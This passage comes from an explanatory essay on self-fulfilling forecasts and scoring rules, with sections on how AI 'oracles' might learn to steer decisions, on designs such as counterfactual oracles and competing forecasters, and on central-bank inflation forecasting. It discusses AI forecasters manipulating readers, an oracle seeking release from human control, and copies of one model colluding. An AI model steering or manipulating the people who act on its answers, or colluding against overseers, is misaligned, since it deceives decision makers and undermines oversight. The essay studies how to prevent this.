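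Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the logarithmic rule. If the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no *symmetric* scoring rule can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead them to the best option. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so correctly predicting a failure earns as much as correctly predicting a success. A ministry could pay more for successes, but it would have to say in advance how much each outcome was worth. That is manageable for a job programme with one target but would be much harder for a national budget, where people disagree about how to weigh hospitals against roads.

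*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting. The usual remedy for performative forecasts is to make them conditional on everything through which they could influence the outcome, so that the correct answer no longer depends on what the forecaster says. But the classical proper scoring rules still don't give the forecaster an incentive to report that answer.

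### Which training methods reward steering

The results so far describe the report that would score best, but they don't show that a forecaster will find it. This distinction matters for AI because some researchers have proposed making powerful AI systems safer by building *oracles*, which only answer questions and don't act on their own. If training an oracle for accuracy taught it to steer decisions, it could influence the world through its answers.

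Ordinary training doesn't reward steering. Suppose a developer trains a system on tram lines like the one with the 80% fixed point, and after each result adjusts the system so that its forecast would have scored slightly better on that result. If the system forecasts 100%, only 86% of the lines succeed, so the adjustments lower its forecast. If it forecasts 70%, then 77% succeed, so the adjustments raise it. The forecast settles at 80% because the adjustments don't account for how a different forecast would have changed the result.

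If the developer instead uses trial and error, having the system try many forecasts and keeping the one with the best average score, the system will end up forecasting 100%. The scoring rule and the tram lines are the same in both cases.

Oesterheld and colleagues analyze several methods in this way. Repeatedly refitting the forecast to the latest outcomes leads to fixed points if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecast, and so does *gradient descent*, the standard way of training neural networks by small adjustments, when it treats each outcome as given. Their version of *no-regret learning* also leads to accurate forecasts. It compares the system's score with the expected score, on the same outcomes, of a forecaster who knew the true chances. Making the outcomes easier to predict raises that standard too, so the system can close the gap only by being accurate. Prediction markets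 come close to fixed points if every trader is small, because no trader can profit much by moving the outcome. However, methods that estimate the score of each possible forecast, including its effect on the outcome, find the forecast that scores best and therefore reward steering.

The same applies to choosing between forecasters. A city that keeps the consultancy with the best record is using trial and error, even if each consultancy is honest. Chance would usually hide the benefit of steering on the tram line, though. If one consultancy reported 80% for every such line and another 100%, each would have to make about 1,800 forecasts, which would take about 450 years at four a year, before the expected gap in their average quadratic scores was twice its standard error. The city could much more easily reward a consultancy by accident for hiding the better job programme, because about 50 decisions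 by each consultancy would be enough. An AI system that answers thousands of questions a day could pass either number within days.

### Experiments with small systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how much the training method matters. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the system does it. An incentive can be present for years and be revealed only when someone changes the training method.

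In their first test, a system had to guess two random numbers, and the best guess for each was zero. Guessing more than 0.5 for the second number would remove all the randomness from the first number in the next round. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to exploit this. *Population-based training*, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often did, because it kept the copies that scored better after making their own future easier to predict. It did so more often with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

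The second test offered a choice between an action that gave a larger immediate reward and one that gave a smaller immediate reward but raised the next one. The researchers set a learning method called Q-learning to count only the immediate reward, so it should have ignored the later benefit. In three of five runs, it still chose the second action 80% to 90% of the time. The system usually repeated its previous action, so in most rounds where it took the second action, it had also taken it the round before and had already raised the reward. This made the action look better than it was, and the system kept choosing it. Judging a job programme by comparing districts that differ in other ways is the same mistake.

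Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendations changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but readers' interests also changed more and the readership narrowed faster. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it can't show how strongly real news sites change their readers, but it does show that a change made only to improve accuracy can increase such effects.

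Hudson tested whether a small neural network would learn to steer a choice between options. The network forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision maker tended to choose those with better forecasts. Hudson's training method took account of how each forecast changed the decision. The network became more accurate about the actions that the decision maker took, but its accuracy across all eight improved at first and then became much worse. The decision maker's results also stopped improving sooner than when Hudson removed the incentive to steer. When the network was wrong about an action, it scored better by steering the decision maker away from it, and training then did little to correct the mistake.

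### Does a predictor need to know that it is one?

These experiments reward steering during training. It is harder to say what a system will do if it has learned only from the past and then starts giving forecasts that people act on. The AI researcher Abram Demski raised this question in his 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in which characters argue over whether a machine built only to make accurate predictions would produce self-fulfilling prophecies.

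In a 2019 reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell argued that a forecaster scored on accuracy wouldn't steer the decision by default. A system trained on ordinary data might represent a machine called Predict-O-Matic as a good predictor, but it would model that machine like any other object in the world. Maxwell thought the system would have to identify the machine as itself before it could steer, and that nothing in ordinary training would give it special information of that kind. He offered $100 for a good counterargument.

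Evan Hubinger answered in the comments that training tends to favour simple models, and that a system that had to describe its own predictions would be simpler if it reused the machinery that made them instead of storing a second description. Maxwell replied that a system can contain that machinery without recognising it, just as people have brains without being born neuroscientists. Neither had evidence from real systems, and the answer may well differ between systems.

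Lukas Finnveden drew a more useful distinction, based on how the system is trained. If developers keep training a system on outcomes that its own predictions affect, training will favour versions whose predictions come true, whatever those versions know about themselves. If they train it only on data it couldn't have affected and then stop training, he agreed that it probably wouldn't look for self-fulfilling predictions. This fits the later experiments, in which the results depended on how the systems were trained and no system needed to know anything about itself.

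Maxwell himself soon found ways for a system without self-knowledge to reach self-fulfilling answers. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, he imagined a system that models another predictor as always right. The system drafts a story of the future in which that predictor makes a prediction and people react to it. If the prediction fails in the story, the system revises the story until the prediction and the outcome match. Operators could also get a self-fulfilling answer by repeating a question and including people's responses to the last answer each time.

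Demski's example was a person who often does whatever the machine predicts. The machine learns the person's habits and predicts them. The person follows the predictions, so the habits become more regular, even though nobody has tried to make the person predictable.

An answer can be self-fulfilling without being steered. In all these cases the system looks for a forecast that will come true, as retraining did on the video platform, and doesn't exaggerate to get a better score. But when several forecasts would come true, something has to determine which one it gives. Bunthut, a commenter who won Maxwell's prize, described a machine that believes it always picks the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. A low answer would prove correct, because the person would neglect the records and buy paper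 and paperclips instead. The machine gives the low answer because it expects to, which makes its belief about itself true as well. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that an accurate machine can still choose between futures for an arbitrary reason.

Hudson lists several ways in which a real system might start to steer:

- It may have learned to search through possible answers and pick the one with the highest expected score.
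- Developers or customers may keep the systems that score best, as population-based training does.
- A system trained only on past questions may have learned to aim for a good score, and may keep that aim once it can influence the answers.
- Developers may adopt a training method that isn't based on gradients at all.

The third possibility is the hardest to rule out by inspecting the training data. A system that reports its best estimate and one that chooses answers that will score well could give identical answers about the past. They would differ only once their forecasts began to affect events.

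The first stage of a language model's training gives little reason to worry about steering, because the text the model learns to predict already exists. The same is true of further training on forecasting questions if the outcomes were settled before the model answered. An incentive to steer appears when a developer publishes a model's forecasts, waits for the outcomes and then trains the model to favor whatever scored best. Krueger's and Hudson's systems were far smaller and simpler than language models, so their results can't show how often a language model trained this way would steer. A ministry that buys forecasts from a language model should therefore ask whether the developer uses scores on published forecasts to train the model or to choose between versions.

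## Designs that remove the incentive to steer

A ministry often can't find out how a developer trained its forecaster, but it can still decide what to ask and what to pay for. Researchers have proposed several arrangements in which a forecaster that optimizes only for its score can't raise that score by steering, though each requires the ministry to give something up.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

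Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst about the forecaster. They treated it as arbitrarily intelligent, and supposed that at least one possible answer would manipulate its readers into releasing it from human control. Their *counterfactual oracle* answers questions about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter. A random device hides a small share of its answers from everyone. When an answer is hidden, an automated system waits for the result and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. In all other cases the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. If F is the result and o the oracle's answer, then

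reward = I × S(F, o)

where S is the scoring rule and I is 1 for a hidden answer and 0 for any other.

An oracle rewarded only for answers that nobody reads can't increase its reward by manipulating readers. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast was hidden, a company earned between 0 and 25. When investors read the forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, while a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed about 23% too low however long it trained.

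People sometimes need a counterfactual answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acts on them. Ten towns deciding whether to build flood walls should hear about the 80% chance of damage they face if nobody warns them. But a city planning a tram line wants to know how many passengers will come once local shops have read the forecast, which the oracle can't predict. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads a counterfactual answer knows its premise is false. His objection seems right wherever the public's response is a large part of the outcome, which is also where an ordinary forecast is least reliable.

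The design is also hard to use in practice. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only one question in a hundred, so it would learn very slowly about rare events such as wars. When an answer is hidden, the ministry must do without it. If the ministry put the same question to a second oracle, the first might start predicting what happens after people read the second one's answer. The oracle also learns only about options that people try without seeing its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden.

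*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a variant that hides answers only in an imagined world the system uses for planning, so no real answer has to be withheld. The forecasts are then only as good as the system's model of a world without them. Counterfactual oracles learn only from cases where their forecasts have no effect. In a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson raised a broader doubt about whether such training can produce incentives that carry over to cases where forecasts do have an effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke show which answers earn the most reward, but a trained system may have learned to pursue something slightly different from that reward.

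Armstrong and O'Rourke propose limiting the oracle to a short list of harmless answers when people must read its answer. This guards against a manipulative essay, but the oracle can still steer outcomes through the answer it picks. For example, if it may only name the share that will rise most next week, it can name one that investors will bid up because of the forecast. They therefore recommend the method for questions where publishing the answer wouldn't change which answer is best.

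### Giving every option a chance

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a design in which the forecaster predicts the result of every option. The ministry reads the forecasts and then chooses an option at random. It can give the option that looks best a high probability, but it must give every other option some chance. It then scores the forecast for the option it adopts and divides that score by the probability it had given that option.

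In the earlier example, two job programmes had a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and the forecaster gained by reporting 20% for the better one. Suppose the ministry adopts the programme with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Under the ordinary quadratic penalty, the forecaster would still gain by lying, with an expected penalty of 0.20 against 0.24 for honesty. If the ministry divides the penalty by the chance it had of adopting the programme it chose, the expected penalty is 0.44 for honesty and 0.53 for lying. When the ministry is a tenth as likely to adopt a programme, the penalty on that programme's forecast counts ten times as much if it is adopted, so the forecaster can't gain by making either programme less likely to be chosen.

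Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions the assistant rarely marks, unless those questions carry proportionally more weight.

They also prove that a forecaster has a reason to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about an option that the ministry will never adopt, any given report earns them both the same expected score. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both because they disagree.

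The ministry must therefore sometimes adopt an option it believes is bad, possibly even the worst one. Making this rarer puts more money at stake. If an option has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being adopted, a $100 penalty becomes $100,000. Hudson adds that an AI system would need enormous amounts of training data to learn from such rare tests.

The political obstacle is probably larger. If one option is to close a region's only hospital, a minister whose random draw selected closure would be tempted to draw again. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that forecasters don't need to know each option's exact chance of being chosen, as long as they trust that every option has some chance. It is hard to convince forecasters that a terrible option could be chosen, and those who aren't convinced have no reason to forecast the effects of closing the hospital carefully.

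*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows how to avoid the random draw. If several forecasters report at the same time without seeing each other's reports, none can be sure which option will be chosen. Under certain technical conditions, this uncertainty can replace the draw, and the decision-maker can follow a fixed rule. This wouldn't help with the hospital, because every forecaster would know that closing it had no chance of being chosen.

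Forecasters may also steer less often than the theory allows. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated one learning forecaster and a decision-maker who followed a fixed rule. In most runs, the forecaster learned to report much as forecasters did when the decision-maker chose at random, but from some starting points it learned to understate certain options.

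Choosing at random removes only the forecaster's incentive to steer the ministry's decision. If the public also responds to the forecast for the adopted option, the forecaster can still gain by exaggerating that forecast, as the tram consultancy did.

### Paying with a share of the benefit

A ministry that wants to adopt the best option every time can give the forecaster a stake in the result. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the forecaster recommends an option and reports how much benefit to expect from it. The ministry follows the recommendation and pays the forecaster in shares whose value depends on the benefit the ministry then gets.

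Suppose each share pays $1 if the adopted job programme succeeds, and the ministry offers 100 shares at prices rising from 1 cent to $1. An expert who recommends a programme with a 50% chance of success will buy the 50 shares that cost 50 cents or less. They cost $12.75 in total and pay $25 on average, for an expected profit of $12.25. Recommending a programme with a 25% chance would earn at most $3 on average. The expert no longer prefers the more predictable programme, and the ministry can infer how likely success is from the number of shares bought.

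Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a payment can't also reward the expert for reporting anything about the recommended option's results beyond their expected benefit, so the ministry learns little else. One programme might be certain to create 1,000 jobs, while another might have an even chance of creating 2,000 or none. If the ministry cares only about the average number of jobs, the expert earns nothing extra for saying which kind of programme the ministry is getting. A bonus for predicting such details would tempt the expert to recommend the option whose details were easiest to predict.

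A ministry that wants a detailed forecast as well as a recommendation could ask a different expert for each. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, an expert who knows the best option recommends it and receives a payment proportional to the benefit. A second expert then predicts what will follow and receives an ordinary accuracy score. The second expert can't steer the choice because the recommendation has already settled it.

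If the ministry consults several experts, it must not let any of them bet against the project, since an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice. It also can't pay experts according to how far they changed its mind, as prediction markets do. Even an expert whose information turns out to be worthless can expect to make money. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the payment that limits the worst-case loss when the ministry can't observe what the experts know or what they spent to learn it.

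The greatest difficulty is putting a number on the benefit. An expert whose pay depends on the number of jobs created will recommend a programme that creates many short-term, badly paid jobs. The ministry could instead wait for the results and rate them as a whole, without writing down a formula. But the expert would then profit from anything that made the ministry easier to please. Hudson similarly objects that the scheme can fail when the outcome changes what decision-makers want or their ability to report it.

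Shares must also outweigh the expert's other interests. A consultancy that hopes to make millions by building trams won't recommend buses to earn $12. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Craig Boutilier designed scoring rules that compensate experts when the decision goes against their interests. They work only if the ministry knows those interests, and Boutilier assumed that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. The other designs assume that forecasters have no such interests.

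### Making forecasters compete

In Hudson's design, two or more forecasters each predict the results of every option. If they disagree about an option, the ministry believes the most favourable forecast, and it then adopts the option it likes best. Each forecaster's final score is their accuracy score for the adopted option minus the average of the others' accuracy scores, so the final scores always add up to zero. The ministry does not have to choose at random or put a number on the benefit.

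Scoring each forecaster by the difference between their penalty and another forecaster's removes the reward for steering. The expected quadratic penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the event's true probability. The second term is the same for everyone who forecasts the event, so the subtraction cancels it and no forecaster gains by choosing a more predictable event.

Hudson applies the idea to the intensive-care ward, where 90% of patients die without extra care and 20% die with it. A single forecaster scores best by reporting the 90% honestly and claiming that extra care would be even worse. The staff then withhold the care, so the claim is never tested. If two forecasters both claim that 95% would die with extra care, their scores tie at zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20%, the staff believe it and give the care, and the honest forecaster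 outscores the other by 0.75², or about 0.56. Each forecaster therefore has an incentive to correct the other's false claim.

The proof extends this reasoning to any set of options. It concerns *equilibria*, situations in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own forecasts. With two forecasters, either can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other, so neither expects less than zero in equilibrium. Since their scores add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero.

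If a forecaster makes an option look better than the best option really is, the ministry adopts an overrated option. The other forecaster can tell the truth about that option without changing the choice, because the ministry believes the more favorable forecast. The honest forecaster would then expect to win, which can't happen in an equilibrium. If a forecaster instead understates the best option, the other can report it accurately, see the ministry adopt it, and also expect to win. In every equilibrium, the ministry therefore adopts the best option and has an accurate forecast for it.

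Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this result for all consistent preferences must subtract the other forecasters' scores in this way, though it can also add amounts that a forecaster can't influence. The theorem doesn't apply to the shares, because they treat successes and failures differently, or to random choice, because the ministry doesn't always take the best option. The result matters for AI because it means developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

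Forecasts for rejected options remain a weak point because nobody scores them. Forecasters have no reason to lie about them but little reason to get them right. Very large errors are still risky under some scoring rules. Suppose a forecaster gives the weaker job programme no chance of success when its true chance is 25%. A rival can then report 51% for it and get the ministry to adopt it. Under the logarithmic rule, the first forecaster's expected loss is infinite. Under the quadratic rule, the rival would narrowly lose, because the rival's forecast is 26 points too high and the first forecaster's is 25 points too low.

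Hudson's partial remedy is for the ministry to choose at random only among options it would be willing to try. Under some further conditions, competition then rewards honesty about all of those options, and the ministry never has to risk closing the hospital.

#### Searching many options

Steering becomes possible again if a ministry lists its options too broadly. If it asks only about "job training", the forecasts can still influence which courses it funds. But a list that covers every detail may be too long to read.

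Hudson's solution is to split the list in half and ask the forecasters what will happen if the final choice comes from each half. The ministry keeps the better half and repeats the process, so it needs only ten comparisons to search 1,024 options. It can reduce this to one comparison by first asking a forecaster which option the search would end on, then comparing that option with all the others together. The forecasters still have to work out what the ministry would choose from the other 1,023, so the method saves the ministry more time than it saves them.

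#### The toy experiment

Hudson tested competition in the simulation where a single network had learned to steer. A randomly generated neural network set the chances of eight outcomes for each of eight actions, depending on eight facts about the situation. In one version, the forecasting network competed against an exact copy of itself. In another, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the forecasting network to produce two slightly different forecasts, which competed against each other.

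In both versions, the network's accuracy across all eight actions and the simulated decision-maker's results kept improving. Hudson then tried to remove steering from networks that had already learned it. Competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the decision-maker picks an action the forecasters disagree about.

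These results are encouraging, but they don't test the main theorem directly, because the simulated decision-maker gave every action some chance of being chosen. A further check that limited it to the better half of the actions gave similar results, but it still chose among those at random. A ministry that always chose the option that looked best would give its forecasters fewer chances to expose each other's errors.

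#### Shared information and collusion

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true chances. A ministry would more often hire forecasters who know different things, which can bring back the incentive to steer. Suppose Ana and Ben both know that one programme has a 60% chance of success. A second has a 50% chance, but only Ana knows this, and Ben believes it is 10%. If both are honest, the ministry adopts the first programme and they tie. If Ana reports 61% for the second, the ministry adopts that one instead, even though it is less likely to succeed. Her forecast is off by 11 points and Ben's by 40, so she outscores him by about 0.15 on average. Ana therefore gains by steering the ministry towards a programme that Ben misjudges, even though competition has removed the reward for choosing predictable events.

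Believing the more favourable forecast also makes honest mistakes more harmful. If forecasters' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points, the higher of two forecasts is on average about six points too high, and the highest of ten about 15 points too high. Averaging the forecasts would avoid this bias, but Hudson proves that averaging works only for two forecasters, unless larger groups can coordinate. If nine of ten forecasters say that the best programme has no chance, the tenth can raise the programme's average forecast to only 10%, even by reporting 100%. An earlier version of Hudson's paper shows that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups change their reports together whenever that would benefit them.

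Coordination helps in that case, but collusion among all the forecasters could do harm. Their total score is always zero, so they would need some motive other than raising it. Two consultancies might agree to copy each other and skip the research, or to hide an option that would hurt them both. Each could still win by breaking the agreement, but firms that face each other on many contracts may prefer to keep it.

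Hudson is less worried about the assumption that both forecasters have the same information when they are copies of one AI model. This is reasonable, but copies would also share any goal other than their score, and they might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. Independent firms would find it harder to coordinate but would know different things. A ministry that chooses forecasters more likely to share information therefore also increases the risk that they coordinate.

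Competition can also discourage forecasters from steering the public. Suppose one consultancy gives the tram line the correct forecast of 80%, another says 100%, and the city publishes the average, 90%. The true chance becomes 83%, and the exaggerating consultancy loses by 0.028. But competition doesn't determine which forecast the newspaper gets when more than one is correct. Two forecasters who both predict a 10% chance of a bank run tie at zero, as do two who both predict 90%, and neither pair includes a forecaster who could gain by changing their forecast slightly.

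### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's proposal aims to leave a forecasting system no choice when several forecasts would each come true if issued, in case the system learns to steer towards particular outcomes. It doesn't try to remove a forecast's influence, because people consult forecasters in order to act on what they hear.

The system reports a set of probabilities, C, instead of a single number. Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the system reports C, and let f(∅) be the chance if it declines to answer. Someone who hears "10% to 30%" might settle on "about 10%" and act on that, so the report should hold up however people narrow it down. Heitzig therefore requires that

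C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

C must contain exactly the chances that could result from people adopting some part of C. If more than one set meets this condition, the system must report the smallest.

To build that set, a computer starts with the chance of the event if the system gives no forecast. It adds the chance that would follow if people believed that number, then the chances that would follow from every combination of the numbers so far, and continues until nothing new appears. This can take infinitely many steps, but rounding the ends of a range outwards, for example to whole percentages, ensures that the process finishes. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest set exists. Unlike the 1954 theorem on public forecasts, it holds even if people's responses change abruptly as the forecast changes.

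In the water company example, the computer starts with the 80% chance of a shortage if the forecaster says nothing. It then adds 10%, the chance if the company believed the 80% forecast and imposed a ban. It stops there because a company that believed the 10% forecast would not impose a ban, which would return the chance to 80%. However the company reads a report of both numbers, it will either impose a ban or not, so the set {10%, 80%} is correct, whereas no single forecast could be. But two conditional forecasts would give the company the same numbers and also show which one goes with the ban.

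Sets with gaps are awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers ranges. If people's response has no jumps, a higher forecast never lowers the outcome's probability, and a range never provokes a reaction outside those that its individual numbers would provoke, the range has two simple endpoints. One is the outcome's probability without any forecast, and the other is the correct forecast reached by starting from that probability and repeatedly correcting for people's response.

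Suppose the bank with correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% has a 30% chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. The system would then report a range of 10% to 30%. If the chance without a forecast were 59%, it would report 10% to 59%, and if it were 61%, it would report 61% to 90%. A difference of two percentage points would turn a fairly reassuring report into an alarming one, and nobody can observe the chance without a forecast while the newspaper is publishing.

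Heitzig offers a more even-handed version that must include every individual forecast that would come true if published. In the paper's main example, investors read a forecast of a startup's chance of success, and any one of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true. Without a forecast, the chance is 40%. The smallest set covers roughly 10% to 26%, with a few scattered points up to 40%, and leaves out both optimistic forecasts. The even-handed set runs from 10% to 90%, which would hardly help an investor. Someone has to choose a version in advance, so the design moves a choice from the system to its operators, who can at least explain it in public.

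When a forecast doesn't affect the event, as with rain, the set shrinks to a single number and the design loses no precision. Otherwise, it loses the most precision when people's responses vary the most.

An ordinary accuracy score can train the system, because the system only predicts f(C), a single number, for each possible report. A separate search program then finds the set to publish. The training must not reward the system for which set the search finds, or the system could learn to steer through its predictions of how people respond. The harder problem is that the system needs accurate predictions for a huge number of reports that nobody will ever publish. Only the published report produces a result to learn from, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the rest.

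| Design | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | Occasions when everyone does without the answer | What will happen once people read the forecast |
| Random choice (Chen and colleagues) | A real chance for every option, even terrible ones | Bad decisions by chance, and steering of the public's response |
| Share of the benefit (Oesterheld and Conitzer) | A number for the benefit | Details of the result beyond its expected benefit |
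| Competing forecasters (Hudson) | Rivals who know the same things and don't collude | Accuracy about rejected options |
| Set of probabilities (Heitzig) | Predictions of how people would respond to reports nobody publishes | Which chance within the set people will actually face |

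## Central banks and lenders that act on economic forecasts

Central banks have dealt for longer than most institutions with forecasts that affect what they predict. A central bank sets interest rates partly in response to its inflation forecast, and it publishes that forecast to people who are deciding what prices to charge and what pay to ask for.

The *Lucas critique*, published by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is a general reason to distrust predictions of what a new policy will do. Economists were using past relationships between inflation, spending and employment to predict the effects of new policies. Those relationships depended partly on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change them. Suppose firms used to hire more staff whenever inflation rose unexpectedly, because they mistook higher prices for higher demand. If the central bank starts raising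 inflation every year to create jobs, firms will come to expect it and stop hiring extra staff in response. The critique applies even if nobody publishes a forecast, because people react to the policy itself.

### Why an accurate forecast can tell the bank less

Let s be the inflation rate that would occur if the bank left its interest rate at the normal level. Let r be how far the bank raises the rate above normal, and a the amount by which each point lowers inflation. Then

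inflation = s − a·r

Suppose the bank can't observe s, but private forecasters can. They publish a forecast F, and the bank responds by setting

r = b(F − target)

where b is the strength of its response. Forecasters who know this rule will publish the one forecast that comes true:

F − target = (s − target)/(1 + ab)

Suppose the target is 2%, a = 1, b = 9 and s is 4%. Inflation would be two points above target if the bank left its rate unchanged. The correct forecast is 2.2%, because when forecasters publish that figure, the bank raises its rate by 1.8 points, which brings inflation down to 2.2%.

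A bank that understands this can multiply the 0.2 by ten to work out the size of the original problem, but doing so also multiplies any error in the forecast. If the forecasters mistakenly publish 2.3% instead of 2.2%, the bank raises its rate by 2.7 points and inflation falls to 1.3%, nine tenths of a point lower than it would have been with the correct forecast.

Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, uses a model of this kind to show that the bank and the forecasters may keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. When b is 9, the forecast shows a tenth of the problem, so the bank could remove the whole problem by raising b to 10. But the forecast would then show an eleventh, so the bank would want to raise b to 11, and so on. Each rule has a fixed point, but the bank would want to change any rule once forecasters had adapted to it. The bank could get very close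 to its target by making b enormous, but Woodford considers this unattractive because it would give forecasters extreme power over the economy.

A bank that could observe s directly would do better, because it would raise its rate by exactly enough to bring inflation back to target. Only unforeseeable shocks would then move inflation off target. An economist who later studied the data would find no link between s and inflation, and might advise the bank to stop monitoring s. Similarly, the temperature outside doesn't predict the temperature inside a house whose heating adjusts perfectly to the weather.

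In the 1980s, some officials at the US Federal Reserve wanted to guide policy by commodity prices and other market indicators because these seemed to predict inflation. Woodford responded that an indicator can stay useful after the central bank starts responding to it if it reflects the causes of inflation, but one that only reflects investors' expectations will change as soon as they expect the bank to respond. In a deliberately absurd example, he imagined the Fed raising its interest rate whenever yields on short-term government debt rose, because those yields had predicted inflation. Each increase would push yields up further, and the Fed would then have to raise its rate again.

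Forecasters also seldom know exactly how strongly a bank will respond. In *Forecasting with Feedback*, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2023) show that this uncertainty can make a biased forecast score best, even when forecasts are judged by squared error. Suppose b in the example is equally likely to be 4 or 14, so that its average is still 9. A published forecast of 2.2% then leads to inflation of 3.2% or 1.2%, so the forecast is right on average but always one point off. A published forecast of 2.16% leads to inflation of 3.36% or 1.76%. Inflation is then 0.4 points above the forecast on average, but the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.8.

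This is steering, because the lower forecast makes the bank's response smaller and therefore easier to predict. It also leaves average inflation further from the target. Economists usually attribute such bias to forecasters who are irrational or who mind errors in one direction more than the other, but it could also come from forecasters who want only to be accurate.

### Whose forecast should a bank target?

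Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, and Woodford studied a fuller version of the problem in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). They considered a central bank that uses private forecasts to guide its policy, either from professional forecasters or inferred from market prices. They looked for *rational-expectations equilibria*, in which people make the best forecasts they can from what they know, act on them, and make no systematic errors.

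They found that strictly targeting private forecasts is typically inconsistent with any such equilibrium. In the example above, if forecasters were sure the bank would bring inflation to exactly 2%, they would publish 2% whatever the value of s. The bank would then learn nothing about s and wouldn't know how far to move its rate, so the forecasters' certainty would have been mistaken.

Looser rules based on forecasts are especially likely to allow many equilibria. Woodford's 1994 paper describes one way this can happen. Interest rates rise when people want to hold more money, so a central bank might create more money whenever rates rise. But rates also rise when people expect inflation, and the bank could then create the money that causes the inflation they expected.

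He considered a bank that tries to avoid this by watching the gap between short-term and longer-term rates instead. In his model, this works if the bank responds mildly. With his illustrative values, the bank can remove up to 40% of the fluctuations in prices and output caused by changes in the demand for money. If it responds more strongly than that, inflation can start merely because people expect it.

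Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own *structural model*, which describes what causes inflation and how policy affects it. A purely statistical model describes only what has tended to come before inflation.

Supporters of *inflation-forecast targeting* reply that the bank should target its own forecast. The bank adjusts its interest rate until its forecast meets a stated criterion, such as 2% inflation in two years, then publishes the forecast and explains its reasoning. The central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand adopted versions of this approach. In the example, the bank's staff would estimate s at 4%, recommend raising the rate by two points, and publish a forecast of 2%. The bank couldn't learn s from that forecast, but it doesn't need to, because its staff have already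 estimated s.

Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting*, showed that a suitably designed forecast-targeting rule can achieve the best possible outcome in a model where households and firms look ahead. They also warned that a bank which considers only the future may allow many equilibria, so a good rule must also account for past conditions. Woodford (2007), in *Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, added that a criterion covering only inflation two or more years ahead probably won't determine policy, because the economy could reach the same point by many paths.

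Woodford helped write both the warning and the reply, and they are compatible. In both, the bank needs its own account of what causes inflation. The reply is convincing as long as that account is roughly right. If the staff estimate s at 3% when it is really 4%, the bank will raise its rate by one point and forecast 2% inflation, but inflation will be 3%.

### Which interest rates should the forecast assume?

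A forecast of inflation two years from now has to assume what interest rates will be until then, although the central bank has yet to make most of its decisions about them. Suppose again that s is 4% and that each percentage point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by one percentage point. Traders expect the bank to raise its rate by one point, but the bank expects to raise it by two.

| Assumed interest rate | Inflation forecast | What the forecast means |
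|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4% | What will happen if the bank does nothing |
| What the market expects | 3% | What will happen if the bank does what traders expect |
| What the bank expects | 2% | What the bank thinks will happen |

If the bank raises its rate by two points and inflation is 2%, the 4% forecast will look two points too high and the 3% forecast one point too high, even though both were correct conditional forecasts.

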